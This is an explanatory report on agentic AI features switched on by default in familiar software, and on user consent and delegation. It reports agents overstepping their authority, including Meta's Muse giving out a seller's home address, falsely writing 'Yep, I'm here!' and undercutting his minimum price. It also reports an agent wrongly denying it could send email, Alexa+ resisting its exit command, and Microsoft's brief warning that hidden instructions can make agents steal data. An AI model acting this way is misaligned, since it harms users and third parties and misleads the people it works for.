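# Agentic features added to existing software: what users know, what they consent to, and who answers for the result

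## What is an agentic feature, and when has a user delegated an action to it?

An agentic feature is a part of a software product that chooses and carries out steps with effects outside its written or spoken conversation with the user, such as editing a file, sending a message or buying something. Booking a restaurant table has such an effect, whereas recommending the restaurant only adds to the conversation. Browsers, office programs, phones, voice assistants and social networks that people have used for years are gaining agentic features. The provider (the company that supplies the product) can add them to software people already have, so a person may have one without ever having looked for it.

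The wider term, AI agent, has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of the criteria now in use, lists scales that grade a system by how well it performs a task, by its role towards the user, or by the role left to the user. The DRCF, the forum in which four British regulators coordinate their work on digital services, defines an agent in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) as a service that takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions. Its definition excludes systems that only look things up but includes recommender systems, the programs that pick which video or product a person sees next. "Agentic feature" is a narrower term that covers sending, editing and buying but not ranking or displaying.

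### One email program in four versions

Take an invented email program and an ordinary user, Ruth. A plumber has written to ask whether Tuesday at nine would suit her.

In the first version, the program shows a short reply, "Tuesday works," under the message. If Ruth taps it, the words appear in a reply box, and she can send them, change them or close the window. In the second version, Ruth types an instruction, such as "accept but ask about the price," and the program drafts the whole reply. She reads it and presses send. The second version does far more of the writing, but in both, nothing leaves the mailbox until Ruth sends it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws a line in the same place, classifying drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible.

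The third version writes the reply unprompted and shows it to Ruth with a "Confirm" button. When she presses it, the program sends the reply. This is a permission prompt, a request for the user's permission before an action happens. This version is the first with an agentic feature because the software sends the reply, but Ruth still decides whether this reply goes to this person.

The fourth version picks out the routine messages in incoming mail and answers them itself. It sends the plumber a yes at ten past six, while Ruth is asleep. She may come across the reply later in her sent folder.

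In the third version, the software sends the messages, but Ruth decides whether they go out. In the fourth, she also gives it the authority to decide whether to send any message it classes as routine, and to decide what counts as routine.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles that a user can have, which help show how big that step is. An operator does the planning and calls on the software for help. A collaborator works alongside it. A consultant gives feedback while the software leads. An approver hears from it only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. (The DRCF's paper uses "operator" for a fairly autonomous kind of software, which is nearly the reverse.) Ruth is an operator in the first two versions. On a plain reading she is still one in the third, since software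 at the lowest level may propose actions if it waits for approval. In the fourth version, the change to one setting moves her across most of the scale, making her an approver at best.

The setting may be as small as the "always allow" button in many permission prompts, which gives the program standing permission to act without asking again. If Ruth presses it once in the third version, she has the fourth version from then on, at least for that kind of message. A prompt can also cover more than it shows. If pressing "Confirm" sends the visible reply and also shares her home address with the plumber, she chose to send the reply, but the program determined that her address would be shared.

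Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the system is. An email program from the early 1990s supports their argument. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, built a "mail clerk" that recorded each message and what the user did with it, such as filing it in a certain folder. It described messages by features such as the sender, the copy list and keywords in the subject line. When new mail arrived, the program found the most similar stored cases (five, in their example), used them to predict the user's action, and computed a confidence level. Confidence was higher when the nearest cases agreed and when more of them were close. Above a "tell-me" threshold, the program suggested the action. Above a higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and kept a record that the user could call up.

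Thirty years ago, a single program could either suggest an action or take it unasked, depending on a numerical threshold. The user set that threshold separately for each kind of action and could set it higher for actions that were harder to reverse. In a default-on feature, which is active unless the user or an administrator switches it off, the provider sets the initial threshold.

### What it takes to delegate

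Delegation means giving a system authority to act on one's behalf, including some discretion over how. That discretion is hard to avoid. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) observe in *Babysitting AI Agents* that people delegate in short, loose instructions. The software has to fill in the rest. If Ruth tells her program to "sort things out with the plumber", she has left it to decide the day, the tone and possibly the price.

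Other writers set stricter conditions for delegation. Tomašev and colleagues say that delegation also assigns responsibility and normally concerns tasks beyond what a simple subroutine would handle. Mateescu (2026) argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that the authority has to rest on the intentions of the person who delegates, and cannot legitimately arise from passive use of a system or from agreeing to a platform's general terms.

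If he is right, "unwitting delegation" sounds like a contradiction, because nobody can intend to hand over a power they have never heard of. That objection has some merit, but the reply to the plumber went out from Ruth's address and under her name, and the plumber will treat it as hers whatever she intended. In unwitting delegation, software exercises authority on behalf of someone who does not know that the feature is present, that it acts, or how far its authority reaches. The term does not imply that the authority is valid, morally or in law.

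Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish what software can do, what it is permitted to do and what the user meant to allow. Ruth's program can write any message, and could pay bills if someone linked it to a bank. Without that link it is not permitted to pay anything, but its access to her mailbox permits it to write to anyone in her name. If Ruth switched the feature on herself, she meant only to let it answer questions about appointment times. Suppose the plumber then quotes £900 for a new boiler part and the program accepts. It has not bypassed a password or broken an access rule, and a security log would show an ordinary sent email. It has exceeded only its scope of authority, which is the set of actions that the user meant to allow.

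The definition in *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on whether account holders may have a machine use their accounts for them, allows the machine to do only what the account already permits and the user has authorised. The account's limits are written into software, but the user's authorisation often exists only in her head and may be vague even there. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen complain that current agents give people no proper way to express it, such as a permission level for each kind of action. This can lead to what they call "delegation regret", where the agent does its work competently but the user would not have authorised it.

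### Three things a user may not know

A user may not know that the feature exists. Suppose a phone installs an update overnight and starts answering calls from unknown numbers, asking callers why they are calling and turning some away, but the owner notices only that the phone rings less often.

Another user often opens the assistant panel in his browser to look things up, but doesn't know that it can also take actions. He types "table for four, Friday at eight, the Italian place on the corner" to find out whether there is room, and the assistant books the table.

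A user may know that a feature can act but misjudge the scope of its authority. Suppose a woman tells her calendar assistant to clear Thursday afternoon, expecting it to block out the hours. It cancels four meetings and writes to everyone invited, which is more than she meant to authorize. A user may also credit a feature with more authority than it has, and believe that it has paid an invoice when it hasn't. Asking the feature what it can do doesn't always clear up the mistake. In one account that Mittal and colleagues collected from Reddit, an agent denied that it could email anyone while it was connected to the user's Gmail.

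These gaps need different fixes. The phone's owner and the man with the browser never meant to allow any action, so everything the feature did was outside its scope of authority, and a plain notice beforehand might have been enough. The woman with the calendar already knew the assistant could act for her. She needed to know its limits, or to have it ask her before it wrote to other people.

### Why familiar software is a special case

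People who seek out an agent learn a good deal about it before they use it. OpenClaw, the agent that Pochampally and colleagues tested, is free software that runs on the user's own machine and can read files, browse the web and send messages. To use it for email, people have to hear of it, install it and connect it to an account. Each step is a nuisance, and from each they learn something about what the agent will be able to access.

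Ruth's email program skips all of them. She logged in years ago, and the program already holds her contacts and a decade of emails, including some from her bank and her doctor. The DRCF warns that an agent managing an inbox could share passwords or confidential emails by mistake. Ruth also gave the program permission to send mail on the first day, since it would have been little use otherwise. In practice that permission was narrow, because she sent every message herself. With the fourth version installed, the same permission covers messages she has never seen. The software didn't require new permission for this, and nobody asked her for it.

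Habit makes this worse, because Ruth opens the program twenty times a day only to read her mail and has no reason to check her sent folder for letters she did not write. Mateescu uses "background delegation" for processes that continue with little of the user's attention, but his main present-day example, Microsoft's Copilot Actions, starts when somebody asks it to book or buy something. Feng and colleagues likewise define the user as whoever makes the initial request. Someone who has not noticed a feature that is on by default has made no request and will not be reading the activity log. She is less involved than even their "observer", who knows that there is something to observe.

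### Has older automation not always done this?

To a considerable extent, software already acts on users' behalf. A spam filter sorts every incoming message and sometimes hides a job offer. Autocorrect changes words in messages to other people. Automatic payments can keep taking money every month after the account's owner has forgotten setting them up. People live quite happily with these features, and it would be odd to say that each of them needs protecting.

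The history is also long. Maes and Kozierok describe a still earlier system, Oval, whose users wrote rules that went on sorting their mail without further instruction. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces autonomy levels from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea machines to the levels of driving automation used for cars. The unpleasant surprise has a precedent too. Pochampally and colleagues point to research on aircraft cockpits, where automation confused crews by taking correct actions they had not expected.

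Acting unasked therefore doesn't distinguish the newer features from older ones, and neither does a user's inattention or the use of a language model. For example, a filter that reads mail with the latest model and moves some of it to the junk folder is still a spam filter.

The open-endedness of the task is a better candidate. According to Mittal and colleagues, older automated systems work within fixed sets of actions and predefined workflows, while agents interpret loose instructions. The spam filter has two outcomes, inbox or junk. The automatic payment has a payee, a date, and either an amount or a rule for calculating it. Even after forgetting about the payment for ten years, its owner, once reminded, can say exactly what it has been doing. By contrast, nobody could list in advance the replies that the fourth version of Ruth's program might send.

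An action's effects on other people also matter, as does how hard they are to undo. A misfiled message can be retrieved from the junk folder, but by the time a user notices a mistaken acceptance, the plumber may have turned down other work. In the study by Pochampally and colleagues, twenty students trusted the agent least when it emailed a professor, and less than in a higher-stakes task whose result they could check. But these two considerations aren't enough to distinguish agentic features, because automatic payments also affect other people and can be hard to recover. Automatic payments differ because they involve no discretion, and the account owner has usually entered the payee and agreed to the payments.

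Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy, how far a system runs without its user, from agency, which depends on the tools it can use. A program whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised all night and do little harm. The spam filter is closer to that program than to the fourth email program, because it has a lot of autonomy but very little agency.

The case for treating newer features differently is strongest when the task is open-ended, the result affects a third party (anyone other than the user and the provider whom the feature deals with or whose data it reads), and nobody can easily undo it. The case is weak for a feature that files receipts into folders, which meets none of these conditions. The old tolerance for spam filters seems about right for it. But the same assistant, started with the same button, may also reply to a plumber, who is a third party.

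## How do agentic features enter products people already use?

Many real people have gotten an agentic feature the way the fictional Ruth did, in software they had used for years. Between late 2025 and late 2026, Microsoft changed what its assistant does inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint, Amazon replaced one voice assistant with another, and Google added abilities to its browser a few at a time. At work, an administrator or the software company often makes the choice for every employee at once. The way a feature arrives affects whether users notice it, whether anyone asks them first, and how hard it is to refuse.

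### A familiar panel starts to edit

Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, works in the Office programs through a chat panel beside the document. For a long time, people mainly used the panel to ask questions. Microsoft admits that the early Copilot did badly when asked to change the document, because its models were too weak to operate the programs. On 22 April 2026, the company announced that Copilot could now make a series of edits directly in the file, such as restructuring a report or adding formulas and charts to a workbook, and that this was the new default.

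The feature is on by default for subscribers to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is mainly for businesses, and to Microsoft 365 Premium, a consumer plan. Microsoft describes it only as "available" to people on its Personal and Family plans, but Thurrott's *Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Add New Agentic AI Features* reports that it is on by default for consumer subscriptions in general. Microsoft had already announced in a public roadmap entry in February, *RM557673* (2026), that the default chat in Word would be able to edit the document.

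Few people read software roadmaps, so they may not know when a tool they already use gains new abilities. Suppose a man has asked the Copilot panel for a year what is wrong with his paragraphs, and it has always given him advice. One morning he types "this one is too long", not knowing that the panel can now edit, and Copilot shortens the paragraph.

Copilot edits a document only when somebody gives it an instruction, as TechSpot's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot "vibe working" mode for Word, Excel, and PowerPoint* explains, and users can switch it off. Daily AI Bites' *MICROSOFT JUST GAVE AI PERMISSION TO EDIT YOUR DOCUMENTS WITHOUT ASKING* wrongly warned readers that Copilot would rewrite their work unprompted and that they could not stop it. Thurrott writes that Copilot performs multi-step actions "on its own", which fairly describes the steps between the request and the result, though the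 user still makes the request.

The alarm still has some basis. The user asks for an outcome and Copilot chooses the edits to produce it. Microsoft promises that people can review and reverse every change, but they do so only after the changes are in the document. That is probably good enough for a reformatted report. A financial model with new formulas is harder to check, as Office Watch's *Copilot Can Now Actually Do the Work in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint* points out, and a wrong formula can go unnoticed in a workbook for months.

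Microsoft supported the new default with figures from the month before the announcement:

| Measure | Excel | Word | PowerPoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly tries by each user | up 67% | up 52% | up 11% |
| New users who stayed | up 50% | up 11% | up 36% |
| Share of ratings that were thumbs-up | up 65% | up 21% | up 25% |

These large increases suggest that many people found the new Copilot more useful, especially in Excel, but they are hard to interpret beyond that. Microsoft gives no starting values, so a 65% rise in the thumbs-up rate could be from 20% to 33% or from 50% to more than 80%. It describes no comparison group, and it had also been moving to better models, which might have pleased users regardless of the default setting. Some "tries" might also be second attempts after a bad first one.

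None of the figures measures whether users knew what Copilot would do. To find that out, Microsoft would have had to ask them before they pressed enter. The man with the long paragraph may well like the shorter version and give it a thumbs-up, and he would then appear in the table as a satisfied user even though he misunderstood the feature. Subscribers who don't know the feature exists would hardly show up in figures on tries and ratings.

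Switching Copilot off takes some persistence. On its help page for people with personal accounts, Microsoft directs them to an "Enable Copilot" checkbox, which applies to one program on one device, so someone who uses Word, Excel and PowerPoint on a laptop and a desktop has to clear six boxes. Clearing a box turns off all Copilot features in that program, including answering questions, for everyone who uses the device. The web and phone versions have no such box. Removing the Copilot icon from the toolbar leaves the assistant available from other menus. A privacy setting also disables Copilot, but it turns off text predictions and automatic image descriptions too. Outlook is easier, with one switch that applies to the account across devices.

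### A new assistant in an old speaker

Amazon's Alexa has responded to spoken questions and commands since the mid-2010s. Its successor, Alexa+, uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. At first people had to ask for it, and Amazon reports that tens of millions joined an early access programme. Prime members (subscribers to Amazon's paid delivery and media service) can still switch by saying "Alexa, upgrade to Alexa+".

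In January 2026, Amazon began upgrading some Prime members in the United States to its new assistant, Alexa Plus, without waiting for them to ask. Members reported on Reddit that the company had written to say the upgrade would be automatic and free. According to Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026), they could not decline beforehand, but they could switch back afterward by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa Plus". The new assistant appeared on Echo speakers, Fire TV devices and Fire tablets.

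Accounts differ on how much warning people had. Android Authority describes a message announcing the upgrade and a confirmation email afterwards. *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* (Ticong, 2026) mentions only a notice after the switch, and reports that many users realised they had been upgraded when Alexa's voice or behaviour changed. Both accounts could be right, since people overlook emails from companies that send a lot of them. Both rest largely on Reddit posts, which cannot show what proportion of Prime members were surprised, because people who were content or had not yet noticed the change had little reason to post.

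The message may also have missed other people who use the speaker. Amazon provides Alexa+ to a member's whole household, but the member holds the account. A husband who has never opened an email from Amazon, or a visiting grandmother, can use the kitchen speaker on the same terms as the person who received the notice.

The old Alexa was already an agentic feature by the definition used here, because it could switch lights on and off and place Amazon orders when told to. Alexa+ can do more things and has more discretion in how it does them. Amazon says it can order takeaway food, book restaurants and rides, and schedule services such as home repairs. Customers can also email it a school timetable and have it add the dates to the family calendar. Turning off a lamp leaves almost nothing to decide, but a request to "get someone to fix the dishwasher" leaves open which firm comes and when, and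 it involves a third party.

Amazon's main evidence that people like the change is that they interact with Alexa+ more than twice as much. But early users had requested it, which makes this evidence less convincing. The new assistant also gives longer, more conversational answers, as Ticong notes, so some of the extra interaction may just be conversation. Some Reddit users found it more capable, while others complained that it was slow or misunderstood simple requests for music.

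The exit command did not always bring back the old Alexa. According to Ticong's sources on Reddit, some users gave the command and Alexa+ ignored it or replied by listing the benefits of the upgrade. Android Authority found one person who did return to the old Alexa and complained of being "flooded" with adverts. These are anecdotes and don't show how common the problems were. Even a reliable exit command, though, helps only users who know they are using Alexa+.

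### A browser learns to act, one stage at a time

Google took more than a year to bring agentic features to its Chrome browser. Chrome's assistant, Gemini, was at first only for paying subscribers. Google made it free in September 2025, according to Engadget's *Gemini in Chrome no longer requires a subscription*. The assistant could compare information from several tabs and find pages in the user's browsing history. Because it only read information, it was not yet an agentic feature by this report's definition.

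Google released auto browse in January 2026 to US subscribers to its paid AI Pro and AI Ultra plans. It clicks, types and moves between websites to complete a task. Google's *The new era of browsing* presents it as the next step after autofill, which enters a user's address or card number in a form. Both save typing, but autofill enters stored details into a form the user has opened. In one of Google's examples, auto browse looks at a photograph of a party, searches for similar decorations, chooses some that fit the budget and puts them in a shopping basket.

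Google designed auto browse to ask for confirmation or hand the task back at steps such as making a purchase or posting on social media. It can also sign in to websites with passwords saved in the browser if the user gives permission. Auto browse is much closer to the third version of Ruth's email program than to the fourth.

On 30 July 2026 Google connected Chrome to Gemini Spark, its personal agent for everyday tasks. Spark had previously browsed the web in a remote browser, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome to auto browse*, but could now use Chrome on the user's own computer. Coimbra and Dsilva (2026), in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*, stress that this happens with the user's permission. That permission is broad, since it lets Spark work through accounts the user is already logged in to and use saved passwords. Once the user grants access, an indicator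 appears at the top of the browser. The Chrome link was limited to the United States at launch, and Notebookcheck's *Google Gemini Spark now uses your saved Chrome passwords* reports that Spark itself was still unavailable in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland.

Google then brought Gemini in Chrome to phones. On 18 August it made Gemini in Chrome available to all Android users in the United States and gave auto browse to the paying subscribers among them, according to *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (Dsilva, 2026). Kanchwala reports in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that by October subscribers in India had auto browse too, on computers and on Android.

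Of the three companies, Google made refusing easiest. Auto browse does nothing until a user gives it a task, so there is nothing to undo, and a user can withhold the passwords or decline the link with Spark. But in a staged rollout, people's knowledge goes out of date. A subscriber who tried the assistant in autumn 2025 would have learned, correctly, that it only read pages and answered questions. By the following summer that was wrong, although the assistant had the same name and was in the same browser. The man in the last section who asked about a table for four and found that he had booked it made this kind of mistake.

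### Someone else decides for the whole office

Employees may play no part in how agentic features are added to the software they use at work. When an organisation buys Microsoft 365, its administrators control many of the settings, and Microsoft tells them about coming changes through an online noticeboard. Microsoft's default settings apply across the organisation unless an administrator changes them.

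Microsoft's notices from the winter of 2025–26 illustrate how agentic features enter existing products. In November 2025, Microsoft gave PowerPoint's agent mode, which edits slides in response to chat, to licensed users who were testing early versions. Microsoft's *MC1187796* (2025) describes it as enabled by default. Agent mode for people using Copilot Chat in Word, Excel and PowerPoint followed between January and March 2026, as part of a package of features. Most of these required no action from administrators, according to Microsoft's *MC1187671* (2025). The agents could draw on the web and on files that the user pointed to, but had no access to the organisation's other data, according to a copy of the notice in itelio's *(Updated) New features coming to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat*.

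In a related launch in February, Microsoft was adding separate Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents, which create and revise files from a chat. According to Microsoft's *MC1187799* (2025), they would be on by default in organisations that had Copilot and had allowed the use of models from Anthropic, another AI company. An administrator might have allowed those models months earlier, after asking whether another company could be trusted with the firm's data. That decision now also determined whether employees had the three new agents by default. Microsoft told administrators that they did not need to act and that it had identified no compliance considerations, though they should review the matter as appropriate for their organisation.

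The organisation's setting made these agents available, but employees still had to call on them by choosing them from a menu or typing their names. An employee who doesn't want them has fewer options than a customer at home, because Microsoft's instructions for the "Enable Copilot" checkbox apply only to personal accounts. In practice, she can avoid using the agents or raise the matter with the IT department, but she can do little about colleagues who use them on a shared file.

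An organisation can also protect its users better than a household can, because it may employ someone to read the notices and test a feature before staff see it. That protection depends on someone actually doing this, since the feature arrives even if nobody reads the notice.

### Windows as a contrast

In late 2025 Microsoft began testing the agent workspace, a separate area of Windows in which an agent can work on files and operate programs while the user does something else. The agent has its own account on the computer, so logs can show which actions were the agent's and which were the user's. The setting that enables the workspace is off by default, and only someone with administrator rights can switch it on, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025).

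In explaining why the setting is opt-in, Microsoft warned that agents can produce unexpected results, and that an attacker can hide instructions in a document or on a screen to make an agent steal data or install malware. It recommended that people read about these risks before enabling the setting. An opt-in design lets users consider such advice while deciding whether to turn a feature on, a step that Amazon's automatic upgrade did not include.

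Even here, one person can decide for others, because an administrator who turns the setting on does so for everyone who uses the computer. A parent can enable it for the whole family. In the early test versions, turning it on gave agents access to six common folders, including Documents and Pictures, if they needed them. Later versions ask the user before an agent opens those folders. For each agent, the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. "Allow always" is a standing permission, like the one that turned Ruth's third version into her fourth.

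Microsoft last updated its page on the workspace in December 2025. An undated guide, Pureinfotech's *How to enable agentic AI features on Windows 11*, likewise says that the feature is off by default and that users must turn it on themselves. Microsoft has treated some other agentic features in Windows differently. The 2026 update to Windows 11, 26H2, added an agent to the Settings app on computers equipped for AI. A user can describe a change in ordinary words and the agent makes it. Miranda (2026), in *Microsoft prometió un Windows 11 con menos IA*, reports that organisations with the Enterprise or Education editions can remove the agent with an administrator's policy, but that people with the Home and Pro editions, which come on most consumer computers, cannot.

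The update also includes connectors, which let agents reach files and other parts of the system. An agent needs explicit permission to read or change files through them, but Home and Pro users can't turn the connectors off. Miranda, relying on a report by the news site Neowin, adds that some of these policies were still tied to test versions, so Microsoft may yet extend them. Users can't remove the Settings agent either, but it acts only when asked, so their complaint is smaller than if they had lost control of their settings.

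The way Microsoft delivers Windows makes such changes easy to miss. Much of the code for a yearly update reaches computers beforehand, in monthly updates, and a small package then switches selected features on. *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) lists several features that Microsoft had held back on business computers and has now enabled by default. They include settings backup and some improvements to the file browser. None is described as an agent, but the same method would work just as well for one. The agent would arrive without the long installation and welcome screen that a user might expect to come with new abilities.

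### What Microsoft planned next

By October 2026 Microsoft also had a more general agent, Copilot Cowork, which can create documents, send email and manage files. According to a tutorial, *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* (2026), Cowork by default asks before it takes certain actions, including writing files. Users can turn on a setting that lets it do some things without asking, such as opening tabs and interacting with web pages. Even then it should ask, or hand control back, before it spends money, sends a message or deletes a file.

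A plan that Microsoft announced in September 2026 could matter more than any of these settings. At the time, Copilot app users chose between Chat, for quick questions and drafts, and Cowork, for jobs they wanted done from start to finish. Microsoft's post, reproduced as *Microsoft Introducing new Unified Copilot Desktop App with Home, Code, and Autopilot*, promises that users will soon only have to state what they need, and Copilot will send the request to whichever part suits it.

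This would remove a small nuisance but also a useful signal, because a person who opens Cowork knows that she is handing over a job. If she types the same words into a single box, the software decides whether she has asked a question or delegated a task. Cowork's permission prompts should catch the most serious misunderstandings, but by then Cowork may have done part of a job she did not know she had assigned. The same post introduces Autopilot, an agent meant to keep working when its user is not working. Microsoft was offering it only to a limited group of testers.

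Other plans seem to offer users more choice. In October, Microsoft promised in a post reproduced as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence* that Copilot would act on a PC only with the user's permission. In November, TechRadar's *Microsoft plans two big interface changes for Windows 11* reported that Copilot would come to the Windows search box as an opt-in feature. Some users doubted that it would stay opt-in. Office gives their suspicion some support, since its agent mode began in 2025 as a feature for testers and became the default the next April. Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* offers some evidence against it, reporting that Microsoft withdrew "Ask Copilot" from the taskbar to, in the company's words, "incorporate feedback".

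### Why providers like defaults

A feature that is on by default starts with every user of the product, rather than only the few who would look for it and switch it on. A company that has spent heavily on AI and wants to show that customers use it therefore has a strong reason to turn such features on by default.

In 2023, Microsoft wanted Copilot throughout its products as quickly as possible, according to Thurrott's *De-Enshittify Windows 11*. But business customers, who make up most of the Windows user base, can delay or skip the large yearly updates. If Copilot came only with the next one, most of them would skip that update and Microsoft would lose at least a year.

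Each provider also stands to gain commercially. Amazon charges $19.99 a month for Alexa+ to people without Prime and includes it for members, which makes Prime look like a better bargain. It also advertises the assistant as a way to shop on Amazon and elsewhere. Google limits auto browse to subscribers, which helps sell subscriptions. It has also developed a technical standard for purchases by agents with retailers and shopping platforms including Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target. None of these companies has published an account of how it chose its defaults, so the commercial motive is an inference from what they stood to gain, though a fairly safe one.

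Providers argue that the tools are useful and that people should have them. Microsoft says Copilot is most valuable when it does the formatting or restructuring itself instead of just explaining the steps. Google's testers used auto browse for chores such as filling in tedious forms, collecting tax documents and getting quotes from plumbers. It is also fair to argue that people who cannot find the right page in Windows Settings have the most to gain from an agent that finds it for them, but are unlikely to discover an agent that they must first switch on in those same settings.

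That argument is persuasive about making a feature visible, but it is a much weaker reason to let the feature act before the user has agreed to anything, because a beginner who would never have found the "on" switch will not find the "off" switch either. Providers can do one without the other. Google put its assistant in front of every Chrome user in the United States and still asks before auto browse uses a saved password. Amazon was already writing to Prime members about the upgrade, according to Android Authority, so it could easily have included a button to decline.

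## Do users understand what they have delegated?

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. As an experiment, he let Muse, an AI agent that Facebook's owner, Meta, had launched that month, deal with the buyers. Within a day, he learned that a stranger had come to his house late at night to collect the keyboard.

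The Associated Press story *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Robb chose "always allow", a standing permission, when he first let Muse into his Marketplace profile. The profile listed his home address as the pickup address. Muse accepted a buyer's offer, agreed to a pickup, and gave the buyer the address when he asked for it. When the buyer arrived, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb wasn't there. Muse did all of this without Robb's knowledge.

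Robb used Muse because it would act for him, but he expected it to check with him before it accepted an offer or gave out his address. He was mistaken about what it was allowed to do on its own. The permission he had granted covered his address, but he had never meant to let Muse share it without asking him.

Muse made a different kind of error with a second item, when it apparently suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Robb understood that limit, so a clearer explanation of the permissions would not have helped him. This is the error that Meta acknowledged to the Associated Press, without further comment. The company also contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. Meta warns on its help pages that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions", but a warning that general is unlikely to lead a seller to expect a visitor.

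Kinchlow (2026) notes in *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address* that the details come mostly from Robb himself, who posted screenshots. His experience shows that a person who tests gadgets for a living can misread an "always allow" button, but one case can't show how common the mistake is. He may have been less careful than an ordinary seller, because he was trying Muse out "like a guinea pig". He later disconnected it from most of his apps, though he would consider using it again.

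In another case, the user and the provider disagree about whether the user gave permission. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* magazine, reported that Muse monitored the notifications on his Mac, including those from his private messages, and that he had never given it that access. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the integration is "entirely opt-in" and that users have to enable both a security setting on the Mac and a connector in Muse. Muse may have exceeded its permissions, or Aten may have switched on both settings without realising or remembering what they allowed. Either way, a professional technology writer was surprised by what the agent could read.

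### Students who expected to be asked

Robb's expectation that the agent would check with him first turns out to be common, at least among computer science students. Pochampally and colleagues recruited 20 of them at Virginia Tech, all undergraduates. They had used chatbots, but none had used OpenClaw, the agent in the study, or anything comparable. Each student gave it five everyday tasks in a session of about 45 minutes, then rated each task from 1 to 5 on several measures. The averages for four of the measures were:

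| Task | Success | Trust | Understood beforehand what it would do | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 4.00 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 3.20 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 2.40 |

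When Pochampally and colleagues asked 20 students what had been confusing or risky, all of them mentioned that OpenClaw had sent an email without showing it to them first. Eighteen wanted a preview. The students were using a test account and made-up documents, so no real professor was going to read a bad email. The researchers reasonably expect that people would mind more if the email were real.

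The students' instructions were to have the agent write and send the email. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send it, but still thought the software should have waited for a person to review it. To this student, "send it" meant something like "get it ready to send, and then show me." An agent that takes the instruction literally will do more than such a user intended.

Pochampally and colleagues present this as delegation regret, not dissatisfaction with the work. Their figures only partly support this. The email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some students may have wanted a preview because they disliked what the agent wrote. The scheduling task is clearer evidence. OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file without mentioning it, and eight students were surprised to find it, even though the schedule was useful and the file did no harm.

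The column on understanding comes closest to measuring whether users know what they have delegated. Email had the lowest average, but the differences between tasks in that column were not statistically significant. The scores also measure how well students felt they understood, which may differ from how well they actually did. Robb, for example, would probably have rated his own understanding highly on the afternoon before the buyer came.

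The design has other weaknesses. Every student did the tasks in the same order, so the email may have drawn a stronger reaction partly because it was the first task in which they saw the agent affect somebody else. The comparison with the submission check is also less informative than it looks, because it contrasts an agent that acted with one that gave advice. Pochampally and colleagues classed the submission check as irreversible, but the agent only identified a file and left the student to submit it.

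Before the sessions, 64 students answered a screening survey that asked whether they had ever used a tool that takes actions across files and websites. Most said yes and a quarter said no, but 11% were unsure, even though the respondents were mostly computer science students. Some of those who were unsure may have found the question confusing.

### Handing over the work but keeping the decision

People who have just watched an agent send an email seem less willing to let one write to others than people who have not. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. They wrote 45 short scenarios in nine areas of life, such as travel, health and personal finance, and showed each person one scenario from each area. For each scenario, they asked how much of the task the person would want an AI system to do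 if it could do all of it.

Across all areas, people answered "the entire amount" 15.0% of the time and "none" 16.0% of the time. Communication had the highest share of "the entire amount", at 25.3%, followed by travel at 21.1%. Mental health and emotional support had the highest share of "none", at 31.8%.

This seems to contradict the students, who were most reluctant to let the agent act alone when it was writing to somebody. Part of the difference may come from comparing imagined tasks with real ones, but the two groups also answered different questions. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of the work the software should do, while the students rated whether it should ask before acting. A woman who hates writing to her landlord could answer "the entire amount" and still want to read the letter before it goes, so she could be as surprised as Robb if the agent sent it without asking.

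Wheeler and colleagues similarly distinguish between carrying out a task and having authority over it. They conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the software does much of the work but a person keeps control of important decisions. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any.

Such explicit requests were fairly rare, however. When respondents who wanted at least some automation described in their own words how the software should do the task, only 8.8% of the usable answers asked for approval, review or a similar form of control. Wheeler and colleagues had not asked about approval directly, so some people may have wanted it but thought it too obvious to mention, while others may have been happy for the agent to finish the job. The answers don't show who belongs to which group, and a company can't tell either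 if it knows only that a customer has switched a feature on.

The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI. All of them had used it, 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, and 62% had a positive attitude towards it. A feature that is on by default also reaches people who are more reluctant. In a separate YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, 58% said they were not very likely or not at all likely to let AI make purchases for them.

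### Failures that users may never notice

Robb found out that Muse had given out his address when a buyer turned up at his house. If the buyer had never come, Robb might not have found out for weeks. Studies that rely on users' reports are likely to miss cases that users haven't noticed.

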